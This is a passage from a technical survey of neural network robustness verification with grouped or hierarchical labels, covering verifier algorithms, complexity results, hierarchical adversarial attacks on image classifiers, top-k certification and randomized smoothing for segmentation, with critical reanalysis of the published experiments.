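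Graded verdicts add several such groups at different levels, each with its own meaning. Within one level, the verifier works as it does for any other query.

### When no single label wins throughout

Here is a small example in which the group always wins but none of its members does. A network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its three scores are

stop = 1 + x, yield = 1 − x, speed limit = 0.5.

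Stop scores lower than speed limit when x is below −0.5, and yield does when x is above 0.5, so neither label outscores speed limit throughout. But the higher of the stop and yield scores is 1 + |x|, which is always at least 1, so the group margin never falls below 0.5.

The candidate procedure can't prove this in one pass. The scores for stop and yield both range from 0 to 2, and the score for speed limit is always 0.5. The highest lower bound is speed limit's 0.5, so all three labels remain candidates. Comparing scores in pairs doesn't help either, because stop and yield can each score as much as 0.5 below speed limit.

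Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. Stop scores at least 1 for x between 0 and 1, and yield scores at least 1 for x between −1 and 0, so the verifier can discard the speed limit label in both halves. Every input lies in one of the two halves, so the prediction is always stop or yield.

A verifier can avoid the split by considering both comparisons in the "and" together. A violation would require the speed limit to score at least as high as both stop and yield. Adding these two conditions gives 0.5 + 0.5 ≥ (1 + x) + (1 − x), or 1 ≥ 2, which is impossible. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds such contradictions automatically. But a real network's scores are not linear over the whole perturbation set, so a verifier may still need to split after combining the comparisons.

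An analyst can also build the group margin into the network by adding a few neurons at the end. The higher of two scores a and b equals b + max(0, a − b), which takes one extra ReLU. The verifier then only has to prove that a single output is positive. In the example, the extra ReLU receives stop − yield = 2x, which changes sign at x = 0, so splitting on this neuron proves the property. Competition entrants already use this kind of construction. The designers of a benchmark for steering an aircraft on a taxiway added layers to their network because the older VNN-LIB format couldn't express a condition linking inputs to outputs.

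Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test cases with the same structure because they expected such cases to be difficult for verifiers. They construct networks from pairs of neurons so that at least one neuron in each pair is positive for every permitted input. With a single pair whose inputs are 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, the network's margin is the same as the group margin in the road-sign example. Most verifiers that rely on approximate bounds start by treating the neurons as independent, so they allow for both being inactive, which is impossible. Troxell and colleagues know the correct verdict from the construction, so they can catch a verifier that gets it wrong. Their wider set of test cases exposed problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in widely used tools.

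### Branch and bound with groups

The split at x = 0 is a single step of branch and bound, which keeps splitting unsettled regions until it proves the property in all of them or finds a violation. A verifier can split the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. A small color photograph has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 regions. For images, tools therefore usually split on ReLUs whose inputs can be positive or negative. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger networks. α,β-CROWN, the winner, adds each neuron split as a constraint when it recalculates the bounds, so a split early in the network can tighten the ranges of all the later scores.

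Because splitting takes a lot of computation, it makes sense to try faster methods first. Maleki and colleagues ran a fast verifier with loose bounds on handwritten digits, and used a slower one with tighter bounds only where the first failed. The combination proved 36% of the images robust in 72 minutes. The slower verifier alone proved only 22% in 156 minutes, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. A group query can use the same sequence, starting with the interval procedure.

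Coarser groups can end the search earlier because each region is easier to settle. If the verifier has ruled out every label outside a small group, it has also ruled out every label outside any larger group that contains it. The same splits and bounds therefore prove the result for the larger group, though some of the splits may be unnecessary. In the toy network with the widened input, one pass proves that the output stays in {1, 2, 3, 5}. A query about {2, 3, 5} would need further work and would end with a counterexample in which output 1 wins.

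This advantage applies to proofs. Marzari and colleagues make the broader claim that their approach takes no more effort than ordinary verification, even in the worst case. But an ordinary query can end quickly with a counterexample that stays inside the group, which leaves the group query open. In the example with stop and yield, one run of the network at x = −1 gives yield and disproves the claim that the answer is always stop. Proving that the answer is always stop or yield still takes a split or a combined argument. For a large network, finding the counterexample might take one second, while the group proof might time out. Real tools also choose their splits according to the query, so even a proof may take longer for a coarser group. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, however, timeouts became less common as the groups became coarser.

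Splitting the perturbation set into regions creates another risk when there are several accepted groups. Marzari and colleagues suggest that a verifier could report a safety level for each region as it goes, but these levels don't give a verdict for the whole set. Suppose the only candidate is stop in one region and 50 mph in the other. Each region fits inside an accepted group, yet the network can switch between a critical sign and a speed limit. The verifier must either merge the candidates from all the regions and then look for a group that contains them, or fix one group in advance for every region.

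The merged list also lets the verifier settle several levels in one search. The network can produce any label seen in a test run, but no label missing from the merged candidates. Suppose test runs on a cat photograph have produced cat and dog, while the candidates are cat, dog and deer. In the CIFAR-10 hierarchy, the test runs rule out level 1, and the candidates prove level 2 because all three animals are mammals. The grade is therefore 2, and the verifier does not need to check whether the network can produce deer.

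### How hard is the problem?

Marzari and colleagues claim that verifying a graded property is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

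The hardness argument is sound if it concerns the network's exact behavior. Ordinary verification is the special case with one accepted group besides the full list, so a method that solves every group problem also solves every ordinary one. *Reluplex* gave the original argument that ordinary verification is hard, which translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks. Solving a puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three options and is satisfied if at least one holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, it uses a ReLU to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of options that hold. The result is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The network adds these results, and for n clauses the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution.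 Further neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The competition now uses 100 networks built on this idea to test verifiers, because the right answers are known in advance.

The other half of the claim, that the problem is in NP, is less well supported. Marzari and colleagues propose as a certificate the set of outputs obtained by propagating the input ranges through the network's approximation. A computer can calculate these ranges and check the groups in polynomial time, but this is just the interval procedure, which involves no search and needs no certificate. If the problem is only whether one such pass succeeds, it can be solved in polynomial time, and the hardness argument doesn't apply because it concerns the exact network. If the problem is whether the network really stays inside the group, the proposed certificate may not exist, as in the stop and yield example, where the property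 holds but the single pass fails.

Two opposite questions are also confused in this claim. The NP-complete question in *Reluplex* is whether a violating input exists. A complete verifier that returns "safe" certifies that the property holds for every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out. Problems in coNP have easily checked certificates for "no" answers. Here that certificate is a counterexample, which shows that the network is unsafe, but nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that exists for every safe network.

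Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. *Reluplex* argued this using the violating input itself as the certificate. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) noticed a gap in this argument, which had not ruled out that the input might need an enormous number of digits. They instead used a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, every score is a linear function of the input, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a violating input exists. As a by-product, they proved that if any violating input exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits.

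Their result covers conditions joined by "and". For a group, the only addition the certificate needs is the name of the winning outside label, which leaves one such conjunction. If there are several accepted groups, the certificate can include one violation for each. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete for groups too, and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem.

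The certificate corresponds to one path through the branch-and-bound search, where the verifier has decided the state of every ReLU. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit, because this bounds the number of combinations to try. In practice, verifiers often need to decide far fewer ReLUs than the network contains. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 each, but on the properties that *Reluplex* settled, the search never went more than 69 splits deep.

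## Do a classifier's errors stay inside sensible groups?

Being able to check whether a classifier has a group property doesn't mean real classifiers have it. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Marzari and colleagues, who ran α,β-CROWN on 50 photographs from CIFAR-10 at the three levels of their hierarchy. Each pixel value could change by up to one brightness step (1/255 of the full range) in one set of queries and by up to two steps in another. Each query had a time limit of 100 seconds.

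| Largest change | Level | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 (exact labels) | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 2 (four categories) | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 3 (animals, vehicles) | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | 1 (exact labels) | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | 2 (four categories) | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | 3 (animals, vehicles) | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

"Safe" here means that the exact label can't change, so that column is the same at every level. At one brightness step, the label could change for four photographs. The possible labels stayed within one of the four categories for two of these photographs, and within either the animals or the vehicles for all four. At two steps, 27 photographs were certain to keep their exact label. Nine more passed at the second level, and another nine passed only at the third. For one photograph, the possible labels didn't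 fit in any group, and the verifier ran out of time on four.

At two steps, the share of photographs with an acceptable verdict rose from 54% to 90% as the groups became coarser. Part of this increase may have occurred because the coarser property was easier to prove, rather than because errors stayed inside the groups. The verifier found counterexamples for only 11 photographs at the first level, so at least 7 of the 18 "abstract safe" verdicts must belong to photographs that had timed out there. The network may label every altered version of those photographs correctly.

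Marzari and colleagues conclude from the results at one step that the network reliably distinguishes animals from vehicles. Fifty photographs are too few to support that. If none of 50 randomly chosen photographs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Only four of the photographs had any errors to sort into groups. Even if half of all such errors crossed between animals and vehicles, four errors would all stay within the correct group about 1 time in 16.

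The experiment also covers only one network, which Marzari and colleagues don't name, and they don't explain how they chose the photographs. Marzari's PhD thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (February 2026), repeats the table without enlarging the sample. Computing time probably didn't prevent a larger sample, since 300 queries of at most 100 seconds each take little more than eight hours.

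### How well would random errors do?

Making groups coarser can only increase the number of acceptable errors, so the results need a baseline. Marzari and colleagues don't give one, but it can be found by counting. There are 90 ways to mistake one of the ten labels for another. At the coarsest level, each of the five animals other than the horse can acceptably be mistaken for any of five other animals, which gives 25 acceptable errors. Each of the four vehicles can be mistaken for the three other vehicles or a horse, which gives 16. A horse can be mistaken for any of the nine other labels, because it belongs to both groups. That makes 50 of the 90 errors acceptable, so a wrong label drawn at random would share a group with the true one 56% of the time. At the second level, the same count gives 22 of 90, or 24%.

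By this standard, the results at one brightness step are unremarkable. Four random errors would all be acceptable at the coarsest level about 10% of the time, and at least two of the four would be acceptable at the second level about 25% of the time.

The results at two steps are harder to judge. Of the 11 photographs with known counterexamples, at most one was unsafe at the coarsest level and at most four timed out, so between 6 and 11 stayed inside a group. Random errors would put about six there, so 6 would be no better than chance, whereas all 11 would stay inside a group by chance only about 1 time in 600. Finding the true number would require the grade of each photograph. The chance baseline is also slightly too high, because it assumes one wrong label per photograph, whereas a photograph passes only if all its possible labels fit in one group.

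The coarsest level is easier to pass because the horse belongs to both groups, so no misclassification of a horse can count as unsafe at that level. A random sample of 50 would include about five horses. If horses counted only as animals, the baseline would be 42 of 90, or 47%.

A more convincing experiment would repeat the queries with the labels shuffled among groups of the same sizes. If errors follow the meaning of the labels, the sensible grouping should pass more often than nearly all the shuffled groupings.

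### Grading a robot's reactions

Marzari and colleagues also tried their grades on a robot in Habitat, a 3D simulator. The robot has to follow a humanoid figure without bumping into it. A publicly available neural network chooses the robot's forward and turning speeds using depth cameras and a detector that reports whether a person is present. The network outputs speeds rather than labels that could be merged, so the researchers divided the speeds into ranges and defined a strict and a relaxed set of acceptable speeds for each of three risky situations.

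When the humanoid walks toward the robot, for example, the strict set requires the robot to back away at a speed of at least 0.4 while hardly turning. The relaxed set allows any amount of turning. (Marzari and colleagues also describe backing away slowly as tolerable, but their listed thresholds require the same 0.4 in both sets.)

They then disturbed the input in three ways, adding a white patch to simulate glare, slightly changing all the input values to simulate noise, and blackening random pixels in a patch to simulate a damaged sensor.

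| Situation | Glare | Noise | Damaged sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid approaches | abstract safe | abstract safe | unsafe |
| Humanoid moves away | safe | abstract safe | abstract safe |
| Humanoid approaches from behind | safe | safe | safe |

With the strict thresholds alone, five of the nine cases would count as unsafe, including all three in the top row. The grades show that only the damaged sensor could push the robot outside the relaxed limits, which helps an engineer decide what to fix first. But each disturbance was tested at only one strength, and the damaged patch is four times as large as the glare patch, so the ranking may reflect these settings as much as the kinds of disturbance. The researchers also used a different verifier here because it could handle realistic disturbances such as glare, but its guarantees are probabilistic, so these grades are weaker than a proof.

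### Attacks that aim for another group

Researchers can attack thousands of images in the time a verifier needs for a few. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the perturbation set and makes the small change to each pixel that it calculates would most increase the network's error. If the result lies outside the set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted image. It repeats these steps, often 20 times or more. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

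Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this method to label groups. They defined a hierarchical adversarial example by four conditions:

- The network labels the original image correctly.
- The alteration is imperceptible, which in practice means that it stays within a fixed distance.
- The network labels the altered image incorrectly.
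- The wrong label belongs to a different coarse class from the true one.

Such an image is a counterexample to the claim that every answer stays in the true label's group.

Their coarse classes for CIFAR-10 were also animals and vehicles, but horses counted only as animals. Errors initially seemed to stay within these classes. When an ordinary network mislabeled an unaltered photograph, the wrong label belonged to the correct coarse class 84% of the time. Under an untargeted attack with changes of up to 8/255, this fell only to 80%, far above the 47% expected from random errors.

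Ma and colleagues then ran a targeted attack toward each label in the other class and counted the photograph as a failure if any attack succeeded. The table gives the percentage of photographs that kept a label from the right class. Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions. TRADES, a related method, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and attacked versions.

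| Design and training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Attack aimed at the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary | 98.93% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| Single network, adversarial | 97.49% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| Single network, TRADES | 95.69% | 88.15% | 79.76% |
| Split network, ordinary | 98.44% | 65.46% | 0.00% |
| Split network, adversarial | 95.57% | 86.38% | 79.52% |
| Split network, TRADES | 94.49% | 86.07% | 81.23% |

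The ordinary network's apparent tendency to err within the groups disappeared completely. An untargeted attack usually stops at the wrong label that is easiest to reach, which for a cat is likely to be another animal. Vehicle labels were also reachable, but the attack didn't search for them. A verifier has to cover every image in the perturbation set, so the last column is the one that matters for a graded verdict. The result doesn't contradict the verification experiment, where the largest change was only a quarter as big.

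Ma and colleagues proposed the split network as a defense. One small network chooses between animals and vehicles, and a separate network for each class chooses the exact label. Each network has its own robust training. The probability of a label is the probability of its class multiplied by the probability of the label within that class. If the first network gives "animal" a probability of 0.9 and the animal network gives "cat" 0.6, the final probability of "cat" is 0.54.

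This design doesn't guarantee that the final label comes from the more probable class. Suppose the first network gives "animal" a probability of 0.55, but the animal network gives no animal more than 0.3. The best animal then scores at most 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. If the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.9, "truck" scores 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and wins. An attacker can therefore succeed by lowering the animal network's confidence, even if the first network still gives "animal" the higher probability.

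Splitting the network raised resistance to the aimed attack by 7.5 percentage points with adversarial training but by only 1.5 with TRADES. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. Switching a single network from adversarial training to TRADES helped about as much as splitting it. The gain from splitting was larger on a subset of CIFAR-100 with 25 labels but almost disappeared on the full dataset.

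In another experiment, they trained a single network with an extra penalty for giving probability to labels outside the true class. With the penalty, the share of photographs given a label from the true class rose from 84% to 87% under an untargeted attack but fell from 77% to 22% under the aimed attack. Testing with only the untargeted attack, the weaker of the two, would therefore have favored the worse network.

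### Does robust training keep animals and vehicles apart?

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training alone makes errors follow the groups more closely. They attacked an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8/255, and recorded how often each true label turned into each wrong one. With adversarial training, attacks could still make the network mistake one animal for another fairly easily, but their success rate at making it mistake vehicles for animals fell almost to zero.

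They looked for the cause in a simplified version of each network. Removing the nonlinear parts leaves one list of pixel weights for each label, and they measured how similar these lists were on a scale from −1 to +1. After adversarial training, the lists for two animals or two vehicles had a similarity close to +1, while those for an animal and a vehicle had a similarity close to −1. The ordinary network showed no such clear pattern. This hints at a cause, but a network without its nonlinear parts computes something quite different from the original.

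Bai and colleagues' near-zero rates seem hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' table, where attacks could push about a quarter of photographs into the other group even after adversarial training. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Bai and colleagues measured these rates with an untargeted attack, which doesn't specifically aim for a label in the other group. They also report rates for individual pairs of labels, and a truck can be misclassified as any of six animals, so several small rates can add up to a noticeable one.

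Both 2021 studies used ten labels and two obvious groups. Later work has used ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that first chooses one of eight coarse labels and then an exact one. In one example, the coarse label changes from "vehicle" to "clothes" as the network's attention shifts from a car to the person inside it. An error that crosses groups isn't always absurd, since the photograph contains both.

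*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces fixed groups with a distance between labels, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The same change to a photograph counts as a smaller threat if it leads toward a more distant label. A classifier must therefore withstand larger changes in that direction to get the same score, and confusing an English foxhound with a fire truck lowers its score more than confusing one with an Irish wolfhound. This rule for scoring errors doesn't show which errors networks make.

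*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant later test, on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. Three earlier methods had made CLIP more robust by training it against attacks on exact labels. All three versions performed poorly when Dong and colleagues attacked the superclasses one level up, such as "equine" for horse and zebra. Many of the altered pictures also made the models get the exact label wrong.

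When CLIP chooses directly among superclass descriptions, as it presumably did in Dong and colleagues' test, it may reject "equine" for a picture that it would correctly call a horse. This can't happen when groups are made by merging labels, because the correct label then guarantees the correct group. Their result is therefore a warning about systems that predict coarse categories directly, and it applies less clearly to merged labels.

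Their remedy is to train against attacks at several levels of the hierarchy together. Across 15 datasets, with changes of up to 1/255, average accuracy under attack was 44.3%, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. Using five hierarchies at once raised the average to 45.4%. These averages measure exact-label accuracy, so they don't show how many of the errors stayed inside a group.

### Do robust networks see the same categories as people?

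Groups such as "animals" also depend on the network and the people who rely on it broadly agreeing about which pictures show animals. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested for this agreement in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and made 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed. To make each picture, they assigned the two classifiers different labels and used an image generator to search for an image that each would confidently give its assigned label. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

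People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to divide them, no better than chance. They also performed at chance on pictures where all ten people agreed.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%. Each person's choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers that disagreed. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched them about 86% of the time, far more often than any of the real classifiers did.

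Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people noticeably more, but a sample of 17 could have revealed only a strong relationship.

The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so they don't refute any proof about a perturbation set. Reznik and colleagues stress that robust training controls a network's answers only near natural images and leaves category boundaries elsewhere largely unconstrained. They tested only networks trained against one kind of perturbation, with one trained copy of each.

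Their labels also bear on the coarsest CIFAR-10 level, which separates animals from vehicles. Four of the eight labels were animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four were vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). The study used every pairing equally often, so 576 of the 1,008 pictures had one animal label and one vehicle label. On each of these, one robust classifier preferred the animal and the other preferred the vehicle. Unless people were evenly split, at least one classifier therefore disagreed with the majority about even this broad distinction. Reznik and colleagues report agreement only for all pairings combined, so their results don't show whether people found an animal and a vehicle easier to tell apart than, say, a lion and a golden retriever.

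## Can the acceptable group be fitted to each image?

A fixed grouping accepts the same confusions for every image, although a mistake that is reasonable for one image may be absurd for another. A satellite photograph of a road through a field could fairly be labeled "highway" or "annual crop", and a photograph of a road through a suburb could be labeled "highway" or "residential buildings". Overlapping groups can accept both confusions without accepting "residential buildings" for a field, but they still accept "highway" for a field without a road.

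In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) used the network's scores to pick a set of labels for each image. They then proved that small changes to the image leave this set unchanged.

### Sets of high-scoring labels

F^k(x) is the set of the k labels with the highest scores at image x. The leopard photograph from earlier scored 5.0 for leopard, 3.8 for jaguar and 0.4 for bus, so its top-2 set is {leopard, jaguar}. A classifier has **top-k robustness** at x if F^k(x′) = F^k(x) for every x′ in B(x). For k = 1, this is ordinary local robustness.

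A larger k can make top-k robustness harder to achieve. Top-k accuracy, by contrast, gets easier as k grows, because it counts a prediction as correct if the true label is anywhere among the k highest. Suppose a photograph scores 5.0 for leopard, 3.0 for jaguar and 2.9 for cheetah, and the permitted changes can move the difference between any two scores by up to 1.5. Leopard always stays ahead by at least 0.5, so the prediction never changes. But if one of the changes lifts cheetah above jaguar, the top-2 set changes, so the classifier has top-1 robustness but not top-2 robustness.

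Leino and Fredrikson therefore defined **relaxed top-K robustness**, which requires top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K. Every locally robust image passes because local robustness is the k = 1 case, and other images can pass with a larger k.

Nothing in this definition requires the labels to be related. If leopard and bus have the two highest scores and no other label can overtake them, {leopard, bus} passes. The scores under test also determine which errors count as acceptable. **Affinity robustness** restores some outside control. The analyst lists accepted groups, here called affinity sets, and the top-k set must fit inside one of them. The condition is that, for some k and some affinity set S,

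F^k(x) ⊆ S, and F^k(x′) = F^k(x) for every x′ in B(x).

(The printed definitions let k depend on the altered image, which is weaker. The explanation and the proofs use one k for the whole perturbation set.)

If affinity robustness holds, every predicted label stays inside S. Predictions can also stay inside S when affinity robustness fails. In the earlier example, the scores are 1 + x for stop, 1 − x for yield and 0.5 for speed limit, so the prediction is always stop or yield. But the top two labels are stop and yield at x = 0, and stop and speed limit at x = 1. Affinity robustness is therefore stricter than staying inside a group, because the whole set of top labels must stay the same.

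### A certificate from Lipschitz bounds

The stricter property is much cheaper to prove. For each pair of labels j and i, let K_ji be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between their scores. An alteration of size at most ε can then change that difference by at most εK_ji. Leino and Fredrikson's certificate for a top-k set is

m^k(x) = min over j inside and i outside the set of [ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − εK_ji ].

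If m^k(x) is positive, no outside label can overtake any label in the set.

For the first leopard photograph, suppose εK_ji is 1.5 for every pair of labels. For k = 1, the closest rival is jaguar, and the certificate is 5.0 − 3.8 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the exact label fails. For k = 2, the smallest difference is between jaguar and bus, and the certificate is 3.8 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.9, so the set {leopard, jaguar} passes. In the affinity version, this set counts only if some affinity set contains both labels. The brightened photograph on which jaguar won shifts the difference between leopard and jaguar by 1.5, the most the bound allows. The altered photograph on which bus won would need a shift of 4.9 between leopard and bus, so the bound rules it out.

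The network has an extra output, "reject", which it returns whenever no permitted set passes. Training includes this output, so the network learns to produce scores that pass. The certificate doesn't use the true label, so it can be issued for new images after deployment. Leino and Fredrikson contrast this with an earlier method by Jia and colleagues, which needs the true label because it checks that this label stays among the top k.

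The calculation takes a single pass through the network, with no branch and bound. However, the program bounds the Lipschitz constant by multiplying together a limit for each layer, and the product can be much larger than the true value. The network then rejects images it would have handled safely.

For the aircraft advisories of ACAS Xu, Leino and Fredrikson accepted any pair of neighboring commands, such as "left" and "hard left". Their network rejected 19.5% of inputs, and it can certify a whole batch in milliseconds. An earlier method based on formal verification took an average of 7.6 hours for each point it certified and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of points. But that method searched for the size of the safe region around each point, while Leino and Fredrikson trained a network to pass at one fixed size.

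### How much did the wider sets help?

The experiments also used three image datasets, including EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land use, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The perturbation set contained every image within a Euclidean distance of 0.141 from the original. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In a small color photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, one value could change by 36 brightness steps of 1/255, or all the values could change by about 0.65 steps each.

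In the table, the column for missing true labels comes from subtracting the other two percentages from 100.

| Dataset | Labels that may share a set | True label in certified set | True label missing from certified set | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | none (exact label) | 74.9% | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | any three | 90.8% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | any label with highway and river | 79.8% | 3.2% | 17.0% |
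| EuroSAT | the same, plus the two crop labels together | 81.9% | 3.0% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | none (exact label) | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | any five | 36.0% | 7.8% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | labels in one superclass | 32.3% | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | none (exact label) | 22.4% | 13.7% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | any five | 27.7% | 27.6% | 44.7% |

EuroSAT suits the method best, because each picture has one official label but often shows several kinds of land. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway pictures. The network that allowed any three labels certified 72% of those rejected pictures, often with a sensible set such as highway and annual crop. Allowing only a few chosen confusions gave a little under half as much improvement as allowing any three labels.

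On Tiny-ImageNet, the wider sets helped less than the fall in rejections suggests. Rejections fell by 19.2 percentage points, but stable sets containing the true label rose by only 5.3 points. The other 13.9 points were stable sets without it. Leino and Fredrikson also scored the largest set that passed for each image, which gives the true label the best chance of being included.

Their most interesting finding concerns CIFAR-100, whose labels form 20 superclasses of five. They trained a network to allow any five labels, without telling it about the superclasses. Of the images it could certify, 78% had a robust set that lay inside one superclass. Two labels drawn at random share a superclass only 4% of the time, so the network's confusions seem to follow the meaning of the labels. But a set with one label lies inside a superclass automatically, and the paper doesn't say that the count excludes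 such sets. If half the sets had one label, then 56% of the larger sets would have stayed inside a superclass, which is still far above chance.

Training with the superclasses did help. The network trained on them rejected 59.9% of all images, while the unsupervised network would have rejected about 66% if it had also rejected the 22% of its certified images whose sets crossed superclasses.

These 2021 results come from small networks. Research on certifying top-k predictions has since extended to patch attacks, in which the attacker controls one region of the image, as in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

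### Certifying "human" when the exact label wavers

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, so the right amount of detail can vary within a single picture. A street scene in the Cityscapes dataset has about two million pixels and 19 possible labels. Most of the road may be easy to label, while the network switches between "rider" and "person" for pixels on a cyclist. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) certify such pixels with the broader label "human".

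Their method builds on randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most frequent label. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin must keep winning. More exactly, suppose a label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ. After a change of Euclidean size d, its share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p exceeds a threshold τ, the label therefore keeps a majority for every change smaller than

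R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. R is positive only if τ is above one half. The 2024 paper nominally allows lower values, but *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) restates the rule with a minimum of one half.

An earlier method from 2021, SegCertify, abstains on every pixel where no exact label passes the threshold. The adaptive method tries a coarser label instead:

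1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and average its probabilities for each pixel.
2. Compare the two most probable labels. The smaller the gap between them, the coarser the level of the hierarchy assigned to that pixel. The candidate is the group at that level that contains the most probable label.
3. Run the network on new noisy copies, for example 100, and count how often the pixel's label falls inside the candidate group.
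4. Test whether the group's true share exceeds τ. Certify the group if the test succeeds, and abstain otherwise.

The exact cut-offs in step 2 are unclear, because under the paper's rule they must decrease from fine levels to coarse ones, but its listed values increase. Step 3 needs new copies because the first 10 were already used to choose the group, so testing the group on them would overstate the evidence.

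Anani and colleagues limit the chance of even one false certificate in an image to 0.1%, and they divide this allowance equally among all the pixels. So for a full Cityscapes image, a pixel's label must fall within the group in at least 98 of 100 copies. Suppose the network labels a pixel "rider" in 55 copies, "person" in 44 and "pole" in one. SegCertify abstains, but the adaptive method can certify "human", which covers 99 of the copies.

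The guarantee covers every alteration within distance R, including one that an attacker designs. The 0.1% is the risk of an unlucky draw of noise, not the share of attacks that succeed. But the distance is small for such a large picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.17 spread evenly over the picture's 6.3 million color values changes each one by about a sixtieth of a brightness step. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, not the original network.

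According to the theorem as printed, the smoothed model's output for a certified pixel won't change at all. This is slightly too strong, because the share for "human" could fall from above 75% to just above 50%, and the model would then abstain. A new run on the altered image might also choose a different level and report "rider". But labels outside "human" would together have less than half the votes, so none of them could pass.

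### Charging for lost detail

A method that may choose coarse labels could certify everything by choosing the coarsest. Anani and colleagues therefore score the results with **certified information gain**. A pixel certified with a correct group of G labels, out of L in all, earns

1 − log G / log L,

and a pixel with a wrong label or an abstention earns nothing. The score for an image is the average over its pixels. With 19 labels, a correct exact label earns 1, "human" (two labels) earns 0.76, and a group of six earns 0.39.

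The table compares the two methods on the first 200 images of four datasets, with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies. ACDC contains traffic scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and the last two datasets cover more general scenes.

| Dataset | Labels | Abstentions, exact labels only | Abstentions, adaptive | Score, exact labels only | Score, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
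| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Abstentions fall by design, because a group covers the predictions for at least as many noisy copies as any label inside it. The score is a better test, because it drops whenever the adaptive method gives a coarse label to a pixel that could have kept its exact one. The score rose by only 0.01 or 0.02, and Anani and colleagues had tuned the cut-offs to maximize it on the first 100 of the same images. The gain on COCO-Stuff was larger with noise twice as strong, from 0.31 to 0.35, and abstentions fell from 45% to 32%.

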